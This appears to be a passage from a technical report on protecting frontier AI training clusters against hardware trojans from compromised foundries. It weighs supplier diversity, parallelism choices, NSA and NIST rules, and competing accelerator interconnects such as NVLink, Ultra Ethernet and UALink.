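When two suppliers repeat the same work, a wrong result goes unnoticed only if both carry a trojan and return the same wrong number, so the chance is at most 0.04 percent. With three suppliers and a majority vote, an attacker needs trojans in any two of them, and the chance of that is 0.12 percent. The third supplier makes it slightly easier to get a wrong result accepted, but it lets the work continue when only one supplier is at fault.

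All these figures depend heavily on independence. Suppose instead that half of each supplier's risk has a common cause, such as a tampered design program that all of them use. There is then a 1 percent chance that the common cause compromises every supplier, and each supplier has a separate risk of about 1 percent on top. The chance that both suppliers in series fail becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101² ≈ 0.0101

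or about 1 percent, which is 25 times the earlier figure. Almost all of it comes from the common cause.

| Outcome | Independent suppliers | Half of each supplier's risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier: an attacker can leak, corrupt or stop everything | 2% | 2% |
| Three side by side: at least one can leak | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Three side by side: an attacker can stop all chips | 0.0008% | 1.0% |
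| Two in series: an attacker gets through both | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Two in series: at least one can interrupt service | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Three repeating the work: an attacker controls a majority | 0.12% | 1.0% |

The common cause makes a leak from three suppliers somewhat less likely, because the trojans tend to occur together. But it removes most of the benefit of mixing in the other arrangements, and adding more suppliers can't bring the series figure below 1 percent. With a total risk of 2 percent per supplier, the common cause contributes more to the series figure than everything else combined once it accounts for more than about one fiftieth of each supplier's risk. If all the accelerators come from TSMC and the attacker controls the foundry, nearly all of that risk could be shared.

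The calculation also assumes that trojans occur at random, like manufacturing defects. A determined attacker who knows that a cluster has two suppliers in series will target both. If the attacker succeeds at one, that suggests they have the skill and money to succeed at the other, so 0.04 percent is the most favorable case.

### The argument over monocultures

Security researchers had a similar debate about software two decades ago. They call a population of computers that nearly all run the same software a monoculture. The case against monocultures has four premises: identical products share weaknesses, different products don't, damage to one machine doesn't spread to others, and a defender can look after several products just as well as one.

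Few people dispute that identical products share weaknesses. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for a computer industry association, argued that Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing had become a security risk for this reason. *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (Ward, 2003) quotes its conclusion that "the goal must be to break the monoculture." Geer and his colleagues compared operating systems to crops and called for government intervention, according to the digital rights group EDRi. Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, fired him over the report, saying he had released it without approval.

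Bradner (2004) worked out that if an organization used operating systems from ten vendors that shared no code, a flaw in one of them would put only about 10 percent of its machines at risk. But Bradner thought this was irrelevant in practice, because a buyer would struggle to find more than three such vendors. Accelerator buyers have the same difficulty, since one foundry makes most of the available designs.

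A well-known experiment had already contradicted the premise that different products don't share weaknesses. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave the same specification to students at two universities. Working separately, the students wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as often as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

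Accidental bugs are only a rough guide to trojans, because two foundries wouldn't insert the same malicious circuit by chance. Any overlap would have to come from a shared supplier or from an attacker who targeted both. The experiment applies more directly to honest mistakes when suppliers repeat each other's work. If two design teams misread the same difficult part of a specification, both chips could return the same wrong number, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

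Whether damage stays in one machine depends on how much the machines trust each other. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reported on a workshop about a US Air Force plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider and his co-author, Ken Birman, distinguished three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in a machine's setup, and a monoculture helps against them because experts can perfect a single setup. Technology attacks exploit flaws in the product itself, and a monoculture makes them worse. Trust attacks exploit the trust one machine places in another, and diversity helps the attacker, who can break into the weakest machine and move from there to the others.

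A foundry's trojan most resembles a technology attack, which is a reason to mix suppliers. But the machines in a training cluster also trust one another almost completely, and every accelerator applies the averaged gradient, whatever went into it. A trojan that corrupts results therefore has the advantages of a trust attack, and each additional supplier gives the attacker another way in.

The workshop advised going ahead with the monoculture and adding artificial diversity. Software would make random changes to each copy of a program, such as where it keeps its data in memory, so that an attack designed for one copy would usually just crash another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended this combination as sensible. Artificial diversity has no close equivalent in hardware, because a foundry prints every copy of a chip from the same masks. An operator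 could shuffle which accelerator processes which layers, making it harder for a trojan to find a particular weight, but the trojan's circuit would still be in every chip.

The remaining premise is that a defender can look after several products as well as one. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, later found flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert administrators. He also considers two products little better than one, because crops owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties and no computer buyer has that much choice. In *Software Monoculture*, he adds that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so diversity can lower its security.

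Schneier's point about expertise also applies to clusters. A developer with a small hardware security team would have to split its attention between two accelerators, each with its own firmware and drivers. Suppose the team knows its main supplier well enough to keep the risk of compromise at 2 percent, but a newer supplier has a risk of 5 percent. With both in the cluster, the chance that at least one can leak is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9 percent. If each supplies half the chips, the expected share of chips lost to a stop payload also rises, from 2 to 3.5 percent.

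His claim that two is little better than one is less convincing here. Hundreds of crop varieties help against many different diseases over many years, but a developer who wants to avoid losing an entire cluster to one compromised foundry gets most of the benefit of mixing by adding a second one, provided it is independent of the first.

### What happens to a single training run

The calculation above counted the surviving chips as capacity saved, but the operator can't use them right away during a training run. Large runs are normally synchronous, meaning all chips finish one step before any starts the next. An all-reduce needs a number from every chip, so if one supplier's chips stop, the rest wait for numbers that never arrive. The run halts until the operator rearranges it and restarts from a checkpoint.

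How hard this is depends on how the operator has divided the work. Take the earlier example of 8,192 accelerators, arranged as 64 copies of the model with 128 chips each, and suppose that two suppliers each provide half the chips. If the operator mixes them by data parallelism, each supplier's chips run 32 complete copies. When one supplier's chips stop, the operator can restart with the other 32 copies and give each of them twice as many examples, so every step covers the same batch but takes about twice as long.

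Now suppose the operator mixes the suppliers by pipeline parallelism. In all 64 copies, supplier A's chips hold the first 8 of the 16 groups of layers and supplier B's chips hold the other 8. If B's chips stop, no complete copy is left. The operator has to load B's layers from a checkpoint onto A's chips and regroup the remaining 4,096 accelerators into 32 copies. The final capacity is the same as in the previous arrangement, but A's chips need software for layers they have never run. If they have less memory than B's, the layers may not fit without further changes. Splitting individual matrices between the suppliers would be worse, because every layer would lose half its columns.

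An operator that has already tested its software on both suppliers' chips and kept checkpoints that neither supplier's hardware can erase could restart much sooner than one that begins this work after the attack. Without that preparation, the operator would still have the second supplier's hardware, but it would not be ready to take over the training run.

Pipeline parallelism protects against leaks better than data parallelism does. Under data parallelism, each supplier's chips run complete copies of the model, so an attacker can steal all of it by compromising one supplier, even if no single chip holds more than a fraction. Under pipeline parallelism, each supplier's chips hold only some of the layers. If three suppliers hold a third each, one trojan exposes a third of the weights. An attacker who wants the whole model has to compromise all three, as if the suppliers were in series, and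 the chance of that is 8 in a million with the illustrative figures.

That protection is incomplete. A third of the weights won't run as a model, but they reveal details of its design, and a thief with enough computing power might be able to train substitutes for the missing layers. The operator also has to keep the layers apart for as long as the model is secret. If B's chips fail and A's take over their layers, A's chips hold the whole model. The same happens if the developer later tests or serves the finished model on a cluster from one supplier.

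Dividing the layers among suppliers does not protect against corruption, because a corrupted stage affects the whole model. For example, suppose a toy model has three layers with one weight each: 2, 3 and 4. The layers multiply the input by each weight in turn, so an input of 1 gives an output of 24. A small change in the first weight changes the output by 12 times as much (3 × 4), and a small change in the last weight changes it by 6 times as much (2 × 3). Training uses these factors, which depend on the other layers' weights, to compute the gradients.

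Suppose a trojan makes the middle layer compute as if its weight were 6 instead of 3. The output doubles to 48. The factor for the last weight doubles to 12, because that layer's input has doubled. The factor for the first weight doubles to 24, because the backward calculation also passes through the middle layer. The chips with the first and last layers do their own arithmetic correctly but still get wrong gradients.

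Data parallelism dilutes errors but doesn't stop them. If a compromised supplier's hardware runs a third of the model copies, its gradients make up a third of the average, and a trojan can offset the dilution by exaggerating them. In both cases one compromised supplier is enough to corrupt training, so using three suppliers is riskier than using one unless the operator compares their results.

### Two layers of encryption

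Governments already put suppliers in series to protect secrets. Under the US National Security Agency (NSA) program Commercial Solutions for Classified, agencies can protect classified data with ordinary commercial products if they use two independent layers. NSA's *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012) describes how to connect two sites over an untrusted network. At the sending site, an inner device encrypts the data and passes it to an outer device, which encrypts it again. Either layer should be strong enough to protect the data alone if a mistake or an adversary has weakened the other.

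Under the 2012 rules, the two devices counted as independent only if they came from different vendors, neither a subsidiary of the other, and ran on separate hardware with different operating systems. Two versions of the same operating system did not count as different. Each layer also needed its own administration computers and its own authority for issuing the digital certificates that devices use to identify each other. The NSA recommended using different encryption libraries where buyers could find out which ones the products used.

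The NSA warned that the failure of a single component in this arrangement would probably stop service. It considered that a low risk because no data would escape and staff should notice immediately. An outage might be a more serious problem for a developer in the middle of a costly training run.

The NSA has since relaxed the vendor rule. Its current guidance allows one manufacturer to supply both layers if the code of the two products differs significantly. The manufacturer has to document what the products have in common, including encryption hardware, operating systems, software libraries and development teams, and show that the supply-chain risk is no greater than with two vendors. The rule had changed by August 2020, when *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion* (Southworth, 2020) named Cisco as the only company with approved products for both layers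 of protection for data in transit.

The newer rule is stricter in one way, because it is based on what two products share rather than on their brands. But it also allows a common cause that the 2012 rule excluded, since one company's management or a well-placed insider could reach both layers. Neither version requires the chips in the two devices to come from different foundries. Such a requirement would be hard to enforce. NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Threat Prevention* acknowledges that it is often difficult to determine where subcontractors made a product's parts.

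### A secret divided among untrusted chips

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes Myst, a research prototype that takes the series arrangement much further and protects encryption keys even if most of its chips contain trojans. No chip ever holds a complete key, so the design does not rely on finding the bad chips.

Each chip generates its own random share of the key, and the key is the sum of the shares. For example, if three chips hold the shares 37, 82 and 45, and arithmetic wraps around at 100, the sum is 164 and the key is 64. An attacker who knows 37 and 82 learns nothing about the key, because the third share could be any number from 0 to 99 and each would give a different key. Real keys are much larger, but they too stay secret as long as one chip in the group is uncompromised.

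The chips never put their shares together. To decrypt a message or sign a document, each chip does part of the calculation with its own share, and the device combines the partial results. During setup, each chip derives a public value from its share, sends the others a fingerprint of that value, and reveals the value only after all the fingerprints have arrived. This stops a compromised chip from seeing the other values before choosing its own, which would let it control the combined key.

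Mavroudis and colleagues built Myst with 120 tamper-resistant commercial chips on a custom circuit board. They measured a computational overhead of less than 1 percent for decryption and signing. They calculate that if each of *k* foundries independently has probability *p* of producing a bad chip, a group with one chip from each is secure with probability 1 − *p*ᵏ. The cost rises in proportion to the number of chips, while each additional foundry multiplies the risk by *p*. Like the illustrative calculation above, the formula assumes independence, so extra chips from the same foundry don't increase *k*. The researchers concede that companies that buy finished chips can't easily estimate *p*.

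Myst splits a key into shares that individually reveal nothing about it. Dividing a model's layers among suppliers protects much less, because each layer is a readable part of the model. Cryptographers have methods for computing on weights split into individually meaningless shares, but these require too much extra computation and communication to train a frontier model. A developer could more realistically keep the keys that encrypt stored weights in a device like Myst, so that no single foundry could expose them, and still train on ordinary accelerators.

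### What security standards require

NIST's main catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, recommends supplier diversity in several controls, with blanks where each organization sets the scope. The control on heterogeneity calls for diverse technologies in whichever components the organization names. NIST says this protects against failures that several components have in common, including those an attacker causes through the supply chain, but warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes. The control on a diverse supply base calls for multiple sources, partly so that replacement parts remain available.

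A third control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Security and Privacy Architectures*, requires an organization to obtain the defenses at different places or layers of its systems from different suppliers. NIST's example is antivirus software, whose vendors release updates at different times and according to different priorities. The site lists the control for the US Defense Department's Impact Levels 5 and 6, the categories for its more sensitive cloud systems.

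These controls favor different arrangements of suppliers. Having several sources of replacement parts places suppliers side by side and mainly keeps a system running, while using different suppliers for the protections at successive layers places them in series. The heterogeneity control allows either arrangement, so an organization could comply with it by mixing accelerators in a way that makes leaks more likely.

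The most specific proposal for AI developers comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier AI infrastructure to be able to withstand the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adapts NIST's controls for this purpose. For the heterogeneity control, the draft specifies only one type of component, the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities. Each connection needs at least two of these devices in series, from different suppliers, following what the draft calls the NSA's "Rule of Two." The suppliers here are the devices' manufacturers, so both devices could still contain chips from the same foundry.

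For other hardware, Thiergart and colleagues are much less demanding. They want developers to diversify their supply base and eliminate single points of failure, "particularly for critical components where feasible." Where the market offers too little choice, developers should reduce supply-chain risk in other ways. The draft also suggests choosing components that several suppliers could provide, but the reason given is availability. These provisions don't require a developer to use accelerators from more than one designer or foundry.

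The task force's draft warns that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. For accelerators, it relies on tamper protection throughout development and manufacturing, physical inspection, and tests of a sample of chips before the developer accepts a delivery. Those tests check that security features work as specified, for example that a chip rejects unsigned firmware, so a dormant trojan would probably pass them.

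The draft's strongest defense against a leaking accelerator is a series arrangement, although the draft doesn't present it as supplier diversity. Hardware at the boundary of the area that holds the weights would limit outgoing data so tightly that stealing a model would take impractically long, even if nobody noticed the attempt. An attacker would need to defeat both the accelerator and the limiter. To protect against a compromised foundry, the limiter's chips would have to come from a different foundry than the accelerator's, which the draft does not require.

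## Proprietary links between chips and the open standards offered in their place

An operator who buys accelerators from two suppliers has to connect them, but the circuits for the fastest links are built into the accelerators, and designers choose those links years before the chips go on sale. Nvidia's accelerators use NVLink, AMD's use a protocol that grew out of AMD's own products, and nobody sells an adapter that joins the two at full speed. A buyer who fills a rack with NVLink switches has therefore largely chosen the accelerators too. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also have their own links, which limit buyers in the same way.

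Mixing suppliers is easier on the scale-out network, because accelerators reach it through network cards and any server with a suitable card can join. But it is much slower. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover* reports that in Helios, a rack of 72 AMD accelerators, the links inside the rack carry up to 260 terabytes per second in total, while the links leaving it carry up to 43, about one sixth as much. If two suppliers' chips can connect only through the scale-out network, an operator can still give them different layers or different examples, but can't sensibly split a matrix between them, because tensor parallelism needs the faster links.

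### NVLink

In Nvidia's current rack design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, each of the 72 accelerators connects to a set of NVLink switch chips, so any accelerator can reach any other through a single switch. According to Tom's Hardware, the rack has the same total bandwidth as Helios. That works out at about 3.6 terabytes per second per accelerator, counting both directions, which is twice the Blackwell figure.

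NVLink also gives accelerators memory semantics, meaning that an accelerator can read or write a neighbor's memory with the same kind of instruction it uses for its own. With RDMA, software first has to register a region of memory and set up the transfer. SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *UALink* says NVLink proved that a rack of chips joined this way can behave like one giant accelerator.

An accelerator with a trojan would give a thief a very fast path to the memory of 71 other accelerators. Driver software normally controls which memory regions each chip can access, but a trojan operates below the drivers and might send requests that no software had authorized. Whether those requests succeeded would depend on the receiving chip's checks.

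### What NVLink Fusion opens

In May 2025 Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, a program that lets other companies connect their chips to its NVLink interconnect. One version joins another company's general-purpose processor to Nvidia accelerators, with partners including Arm and Qualcomm. The other lets a company build a rack of its own accelerators around NVLink switches. Amazon said in December 2025 that its future Trainium4 accelerator would support NVLink Fusion.

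The switch chips and the protocol remain Nvidia's. The designer of a custom accelerator can use them by adding a connecting circuit that Nvidia supplies or licenses, for example as a chiplet (a small separate die in the same package). Nvidia has promoted the program for racks of custom accelerators, not for racks that mix those with Nvidia's own accelerators.

NVLink Fusion gives buyers a wider choice of accelerators, but in one respect it makes their suppliers less independent under the test for independent suppliers. A Trainium chip with an Amazon link and an Nvidia accelerator have different designers. Once the Trainium chip contains Nvidia's connecting circuit, an insider at Nvidia who tampered with that circuit could compromise both products.

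### InfiniBand and the move to Ethernet

InfiniBand, the other link on which Nvidia built its position, began around 2000 as an open industry standard, and several companies once made parts for it. The most successful was Mellanox, which Nvidia bought in 2020. Intel entered the business by acquisition, then moved to a different technology and later spun that off. Nvidia now makes practically all new InfiniBand switches and network cards. Anyone may still build to the specification, but buyers will struggle to find a second supplier.

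Nvidia continues to develop InfiniBand. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda, Cutting 3kW Per Rack*, reports that the cloud company Lambda received the first of Nvidia's Quantum-X InfiniBand switches in June 2026. The switches save power by placing the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip.

InfiniBand has nevertheless lost its lead. The market-research firm Dell'Oro estimated that it had more than 80 percent of the market for networks between AI servers in late 2023, and Ethernet overtook it during 2025. These estimates count equipment sales, so they lag behind operators' plans and only roughly indicate how many clusters use each technology. Futurum Group's *Marvell’s XConn Buy Yields a Two-Pronged Open Fabric Play Against NVLink* attributes Ethernet's success to availability, flexibility and cost rather than performance, where InfiniBand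 was widely acknowledged to be better. The analysts expect a similar shift inside the rack, with open alternatives gaining share while NVLink keeps its performance lead.

A company can switch to Ethernet and still buy its network from Nvidia. xAI chose Ethernet for Colossus, its cluster of 100,000 Nvidia accelerators, and bought Nvidia's Spectrum switches for it. The purchase counts toward Ethernet's share in market statistics, but Nvidia designed both the accelerators and the network, as it would have in an InfiniBand cluster.

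### How Ultra Ethernet moves data

Ultra Ethernet is an attempt to make Ethernet good enough for the largest clusters without tying the buyer to one company. AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft began the work in 2022, and more than 100 companies had joined by the end of 2024. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, explain the reasoning behind the 562-page specification they helped write.

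Earlier AI clusters on Ethernet used RoCE, which adapts InfiniBand's transport, the rules for getting data from sender to receiver. RoCE is designed for networks that deliver every packet in order. To avoid losing packets, a switch whose buffer is filling up signals its neighbor to pause. The neighbor's buffer then fills too, and the congestion can spread to traffic that wasn't heading for the congested spot.

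Keeping packets in order also wastes capacity. A large network has many equally short paths between two machines. The switch chooses one by applying a hash function, a formula that turns the addresses in a packet's header into a seemingly random number. All packets in one flow have the same addresses, so they all take the same path. Training produces a small number of very heavy flows, and two that land on the same path get half of its capacity each. Suppose 16 heavy flows pick at random among 16 paths. The chance that each gets a path to itself is

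16! / 16¹⁶ ≈ 0.0000011

or about 1 in 880,000. On average, almost six of the paths would carry nothing.

Ultra Ethernet reuses one header field for an entropy value, a number the sender can change with every packet. The switch includes this number in its hash, so the packets of a single flow spread over many paths, which is called packet spraying. Two packets can still collide. In a small example network with 16 paths between distant machines, Hoefler and colleagues calculate that two random entropy values lead to the same path 6.25 percent of the time. But such a collision is very brief, and the switch's buffer can absorb it.

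Sprayed packets arrive out of order. The receiving network card writes each packet directly to its place in memory without waiting to sort them, and tracks which ones have arrived. Whichever packet arrives first sets up this record, and the cards discard it when they no longer need it. An older transport has to establish a connection in advance and keep it open, which becomes a burden when a machine may need to reach many thousands of others.

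Ultra Ethernet also tolerates losses, so a congested switch can drop packets and the sender resends them. The switch can optionally discard a packet's contents and forward only the header, so the receiver can immediately detect what is missing. The transport also includes encryption.

Two more options apply to the link between neighboring devices. With link-level retry, the receiving device checks each frame and requests a new copy if it finds damage, without involving the rest of the network. With credit-based flow control, the receiver gives the sender credits for the free space in its buffer. If there is room for eight frames, the sender starts with eight credits, uses one for each frame and stops at zero until the receiver frees some space and returns a credit. The buffer therefore can't overflow, and there is no need to estimate when to send a pause signal.

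These two features matter most inside the rack. A technical comparison of scale-up links on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, gives a typical rate of one wrong bit in 10¹⁵ after error correction. At that rate, a single 100-gigabit link would have an error every 2.78 hours, and a Helios rack running at its full 260 terabytes per second would have about two every second. An accelerator reading a neighbor's memory can't tolerate an uncorrected error, which could abort the program. APNIC also reports that pause signals need twice as much buffer space as credits.

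Ultra Ethernet requires little of switches beyond spreading traffic over equal paths and marking packets when congestion builds up, which existing data center switches can do. But the network cards must implement the new transport, as SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* points out. An operator could therefore introduce Ultra Ethernet by replacing the cards and keeping the switches.

The specification deliberately leaves room for manufacturers to compete. It suggests several ways to balance load and detect losses but doesn't prescribe one. It also defines three profiles, one for scientific computing and two for AI. Two devices with different profiles can negotiate the features they have in common. Cards from two companies could therefore conform to the specification but perform differently.

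### Where Ultra Ethernet stands

The consortium released version 1.0 of its specification on June 11, 2025, and a maintenance version, 1.0.2, in January 2026. In its launch announcement, *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* (Meanor, 2025), the consortium promised "seamless multi-vendor integration," said that compliance programs were already in progress, and invited companies to take part in upcoming interoperability tests. Because a manufacturer can describe its own product as compliant or "ready," a buyer should ask for test results on the particular cards and switches it plans to use.

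The first Ultra Ethernet cards exist, but their deployment on the scale of a frontier training run depends largely on AMD's Helios rack. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* names AMD's 400-gigabit Pensando Pollara card and its 800-gigabit successor, Vulcano, which Helios will use. AMD launched Helios in July 2026, and Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have committed to gigawatt-scale deployments. Mass production is due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to The Next Web. Ultra Ethernet has strong backing but less of a record in very large clusters than InfiniBand or RoCE.

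### UALink

Ultra Ethernet 1.0 mainly targets the network between racks. For the links inside racks, AMD and other companies formed the UALink Consortium to create an open equivalent of NVLink. insideHPC's *UALink Consortium Releases Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Spec* (2025) describes the first version, released in April 2025, which supports up to 1,024 accelerators in one group at 200 gigabits per second per lane. A lane is a single data channel, and an accelerator would need 72 of them to match Nvidia's 3.6 terabytes per second, counting both directions.

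Kurtis Bowman, chairman of the UALink consortium, said the specification draws very heavily on AMD's Infinity Fabric, according to The Register's *UALink debuts its first AI interconnect spec* (2025). UALink's electrical signalling comes from Ethernet, which lets manufacturers reuse cables, connectors and circuits they already have.

Above that level, UALink differs from Ethernet. Each request reads or writes up to 256 bytes of another accelerator's memory. The hardware divides requests into 64-byte units and packs these into 640-byte frames. Because the units are all the same size, a switch can be simpler than one that handles Ethernet packets of varying length. A one-megabyte transfer takes about 4,000 requests, and the receiving accelerator can start work on the first data before the rest arrives.

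How much this simplicity is worth is a matter of dispute. NAND Research's *UALink Consortium Releases UALink 1.0* lists a claim that UALink switch chips need between a half and a third of the silicon of comparable Ethernet chips. Bowman later told the trade publication Converge Digest that Ethernet needs about three to four times as much, a noticeably larger advantage. APNIC estimated the time for a memory read, from the request leaving one accelerator to the data coming back:

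| Type of switch | Delay in the switch, each way | Total for one read |
|---|---|---|
| UALink | 75 ns | about 942 ns |
| Ethernet, built for scale-up | 100 ns | about 992 ns |
| Ethernet, shared with scale-out | 200 ns | about 1,192 ns |

A specialized Ethernet switch is only about 5 percent slower than a UALink switch, because most of the total delay comes from the signalling circuits and cables, which take the same time in every case. These are rough estimates from before any UALink switch existed. If they are right, UALink's speed advantage is too small to justify a long wait for the hardware.

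UALink 2.0, from April 2026, lets the switch do some of the computing. Without that, accelerators sum their gradients by passing data among themselves, and in a common method each of eight chips sends 1.75 times the size of its gradient. With in-network computing, each chip sends its gradient once, and the switch adds them up and returns the total to every chip. Bowman put the improvement at 15 to 20 percent for certain workloads and compared the feature to SHARP, which Nvidia already offers.

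Summing gradients in the switch also gives the switch chip more power over the training run. The switch has to read the gradients to add them, so the accelerators can't use ordinary encryption to keep them secret from it. In the earlier example, four accelerators had gradients that summed to 1.2. A trojan in the switch could return 5.7 instead, and all four would apply that result even though none of them had malfunctioned.

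### The missing UALink switches

A group of 72 accelerators needs switches, and nobody is known to have put a native UALink switch into production. The consortium expected accelerators and switches to be generally available around 2027, which was too late for AMD. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* explains that AMD instead carries UALink requests inside Ethernet frames, called UALink over Ethernet, and uses Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 Ethernet switch chips. Each rack has 12 of these chips, and each accelerator has six lanes to every chip, giving the accelerator the 72 lanes needed to match NVLink.

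In early 2026, it still seemed possible that native UALink switches would arrive soon. Tom's Hardware named Astera Labs, Auradine, Enfabrica and XConn as possible suppliers and remarked that UALink over Ethernet is "not exactly a way UALink was meant to be used." Press reports said Nvidia had already hired Enfabrica's chief executive and licensed the company's technology in 2025. Marvell bought XConn.

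*UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reported on December 4, 2026, that Marvell had stopped developing native UALink switches and would concentrate on UALink over Ethernet and other Ethernet-based links. Marvell's chief executive told investors that "Ethernet always wins," and the article describes UALink as about to be supplanted. At most two of the four candidates remain.

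This is a setback for native UALink, though perhaps less of one for the protocol. If Helios sells as planned, AMD's customers will be using UALink requests in large numbers, carried over Ethernet. An operator planning a cluster today should not count on native UALink switches from even one established supplier, let alone two.

### Ethernet's own offers for the rack

Broadcom published a competing design, Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), in April 2025. An accelerator collects read and write requests for the same destination and sends them together in one Ethernet frame, which spreads the frame's fixed overhead over more data. APNIC calculates that data makes up 81 percent of the bytes in a frame with one 256-byte request and 90.7 percent in a frame with five. UALink's backers claim 93 percent. With bundling, the first request may have to wait for the others.

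SUE leaves the request format to the accelerator's designer. This makes it attractive to a company that already has its own format, because the engineers only have to wrap its requests in Ethernet frames. But accelerators from two companies could plug into the same switch and be unable to interpret each other's frames.

A broader group works on Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN) at the Open Compute Project, an organization that publishes shared designs for data center hardware. Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics* describes the first version, which appeared four months after the project started in the fall of 2025. Meta and Microsoft led the work. ESUN replaces the usual internet headers with a 4-byte header, saving 20 to 40 bytes per packet, and supports the retry and credit features from Ultra Ethernet. The founding members include AMD,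 Broadcom, Marvell, OpenAI and Nvidia, although ESUN is an alternative to Nvidia's own link.

ESUN standardizes how switches forward and protect frames. It doesn't define the memory requests inside them, so a designer could combine it with UALink's request format or a proprietary one.

| Link | Main use | Who makes the switch chips | Who defines the requests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
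| NVLink | Inside the rack | Nvidia | Nvidia | Widely used |
| Native UALink | Inside the rack | None known in production | UALink Consortium | Marvell has dropped its switches |
| UALink over Ethernet | Inside the rack | Broadcom, in Helios | UALink Consortium | Arriving with Helios |
| SUE | Inside the rack | Broadcom; others could | Each accelerator designer | Published design |
| ESUN | Inside the rack | Any Ethernet chip maker that adopts it | Left open | Version 1.0 published |
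| InfiniBand | Between racks | Nvidia | InfiniBand Trade Association | Widely used, losing share |
| Ultra Ethernet | Between racks | Any Ethernet chip maker | Ultra Ethernet Consortium | First cards available |

Much of Ethernet's appeal is that an operator can use the same switches everywhere, but APNIC questions whether any of the Ethernet designs can keep this advantage. To approach UALink's speed, manufacturers have to remove most of the features that make it possible. The result could be a specialized switch that works only inside the rack and keeps little of Ethernet except the name and the signalling.

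### What an open standard lets a buyer combine

Bowman says UALink lets customers mix processor, accelerator and switch vendors. That could mean that AMD's accelerators can work in one group with another company's, or only that a buyer can use one company's accelerators with another's switches.

Products give the weaker reading some support. AMD presents Helios as part of an open ecosystem with a choice of switches, network cards and management software, but the rack contains AMD accelerators, AMD processors and AMD network cards. Even the small computers that manage the switch trays use AMD chips. Only the switch chips come from another major designer, Broadcom. HPE sells a version with its own Juniper networking hardware, but insideHPC's *HPE to Offer AMD Helios AI Rack-Scale Architecture with Ethernet* (2025) notes that this version also uses Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip.

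Putting two companies' accelerators in one group would take much more. They would need compatible signals and frames, which Ethernet can provide, and a common format for memory requests, which UALink provides and SUE does not. Each chip would also have to expose its memory in a form the other's software could use. A program would have to coordinate collective operations across both, but each vendor's communication library mainly serves its own chips. UALink removes one large obstacle, but no one has publicly demonstrated a training run in which two companies' accelerators share a UALink group.

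UALink could support a more modest kind of mixing, in which two companies' accelerators share switches but not memory. An operator can divide a group into virtual pods, and accelerators in different pods can't communicate even if they use the same switches. This fits the consortium's pitch to smaller cloud companies, which Briefly's *UALink delivers 2.0 spec before v. 1.0 silicon ships* summarizes as a chance to build one interconnect for whatever accelerators they deploy.

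The consortium's best argument is that, over several years, a common format for accelerators would let a cloud company change suppliers without redesigning its racks and would make switch makers compete on price. Bowman acknowledges that rival standards will coexist for a while but expects customers to settle on the most effective. Skeptics can point to the missing switches, to InfiniBand's history, and to the consortium's own leaders, who have suggested that UALink may not match NVLink until a version 3.0. So far, customers seem to be settling more on Ethernet than on native UALink. For mixing accelerators, the important question is whether chip designers keep UALink's request format through that shift or return to private ones.

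Being unable to mix suppliers within a group of accelerators that share memory weakens protection against a compromised foundry less than it seems to. These accelerators have the fewest safeguards between them of any parts of the cluster. If a group contained two companies' chips, a trojan in either company's chips would have a path to the weights on both, and the group would probably stop if either half did. An operator can still use different suppliers for different layers or model copies by keeping each group on one supplier and connecting the groups over the scale-out network, where the network cards between groups can be used to restrict traffic.

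Separating the switch designer from the accelerator designer also adds risk. Insiders at either AMD or Broadcom could stop a Helios rack, while an NVLink rack is exposed to insiders at only one company. If AMD and Broadcom are equally risky, that roughly doubles the chance that someone can stop the rack. But the separation could also make a compromised switch replaceable. If someone finds a trojan in an NVLink switch, the owner of an Nvidia rack has no other supplier. The owner of an Ethernet-based rack could in principle have another manufacturer's chip built into new switch trays, provided that chip supports the same features and AMD's software has been made to work with it.

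## Using switches and network cards from several suppliers

Operators already mix suppliers in the scale-out network. Any maker's Ethernet switch can forward the packets, because a switch only has to read the address at the front of each one and pick an outgoing port. A second brand of accelerator, by contrast, requires a great deal of new programming, because an accelerator has to run the developer's software and do arithmetic on the model's numbers.

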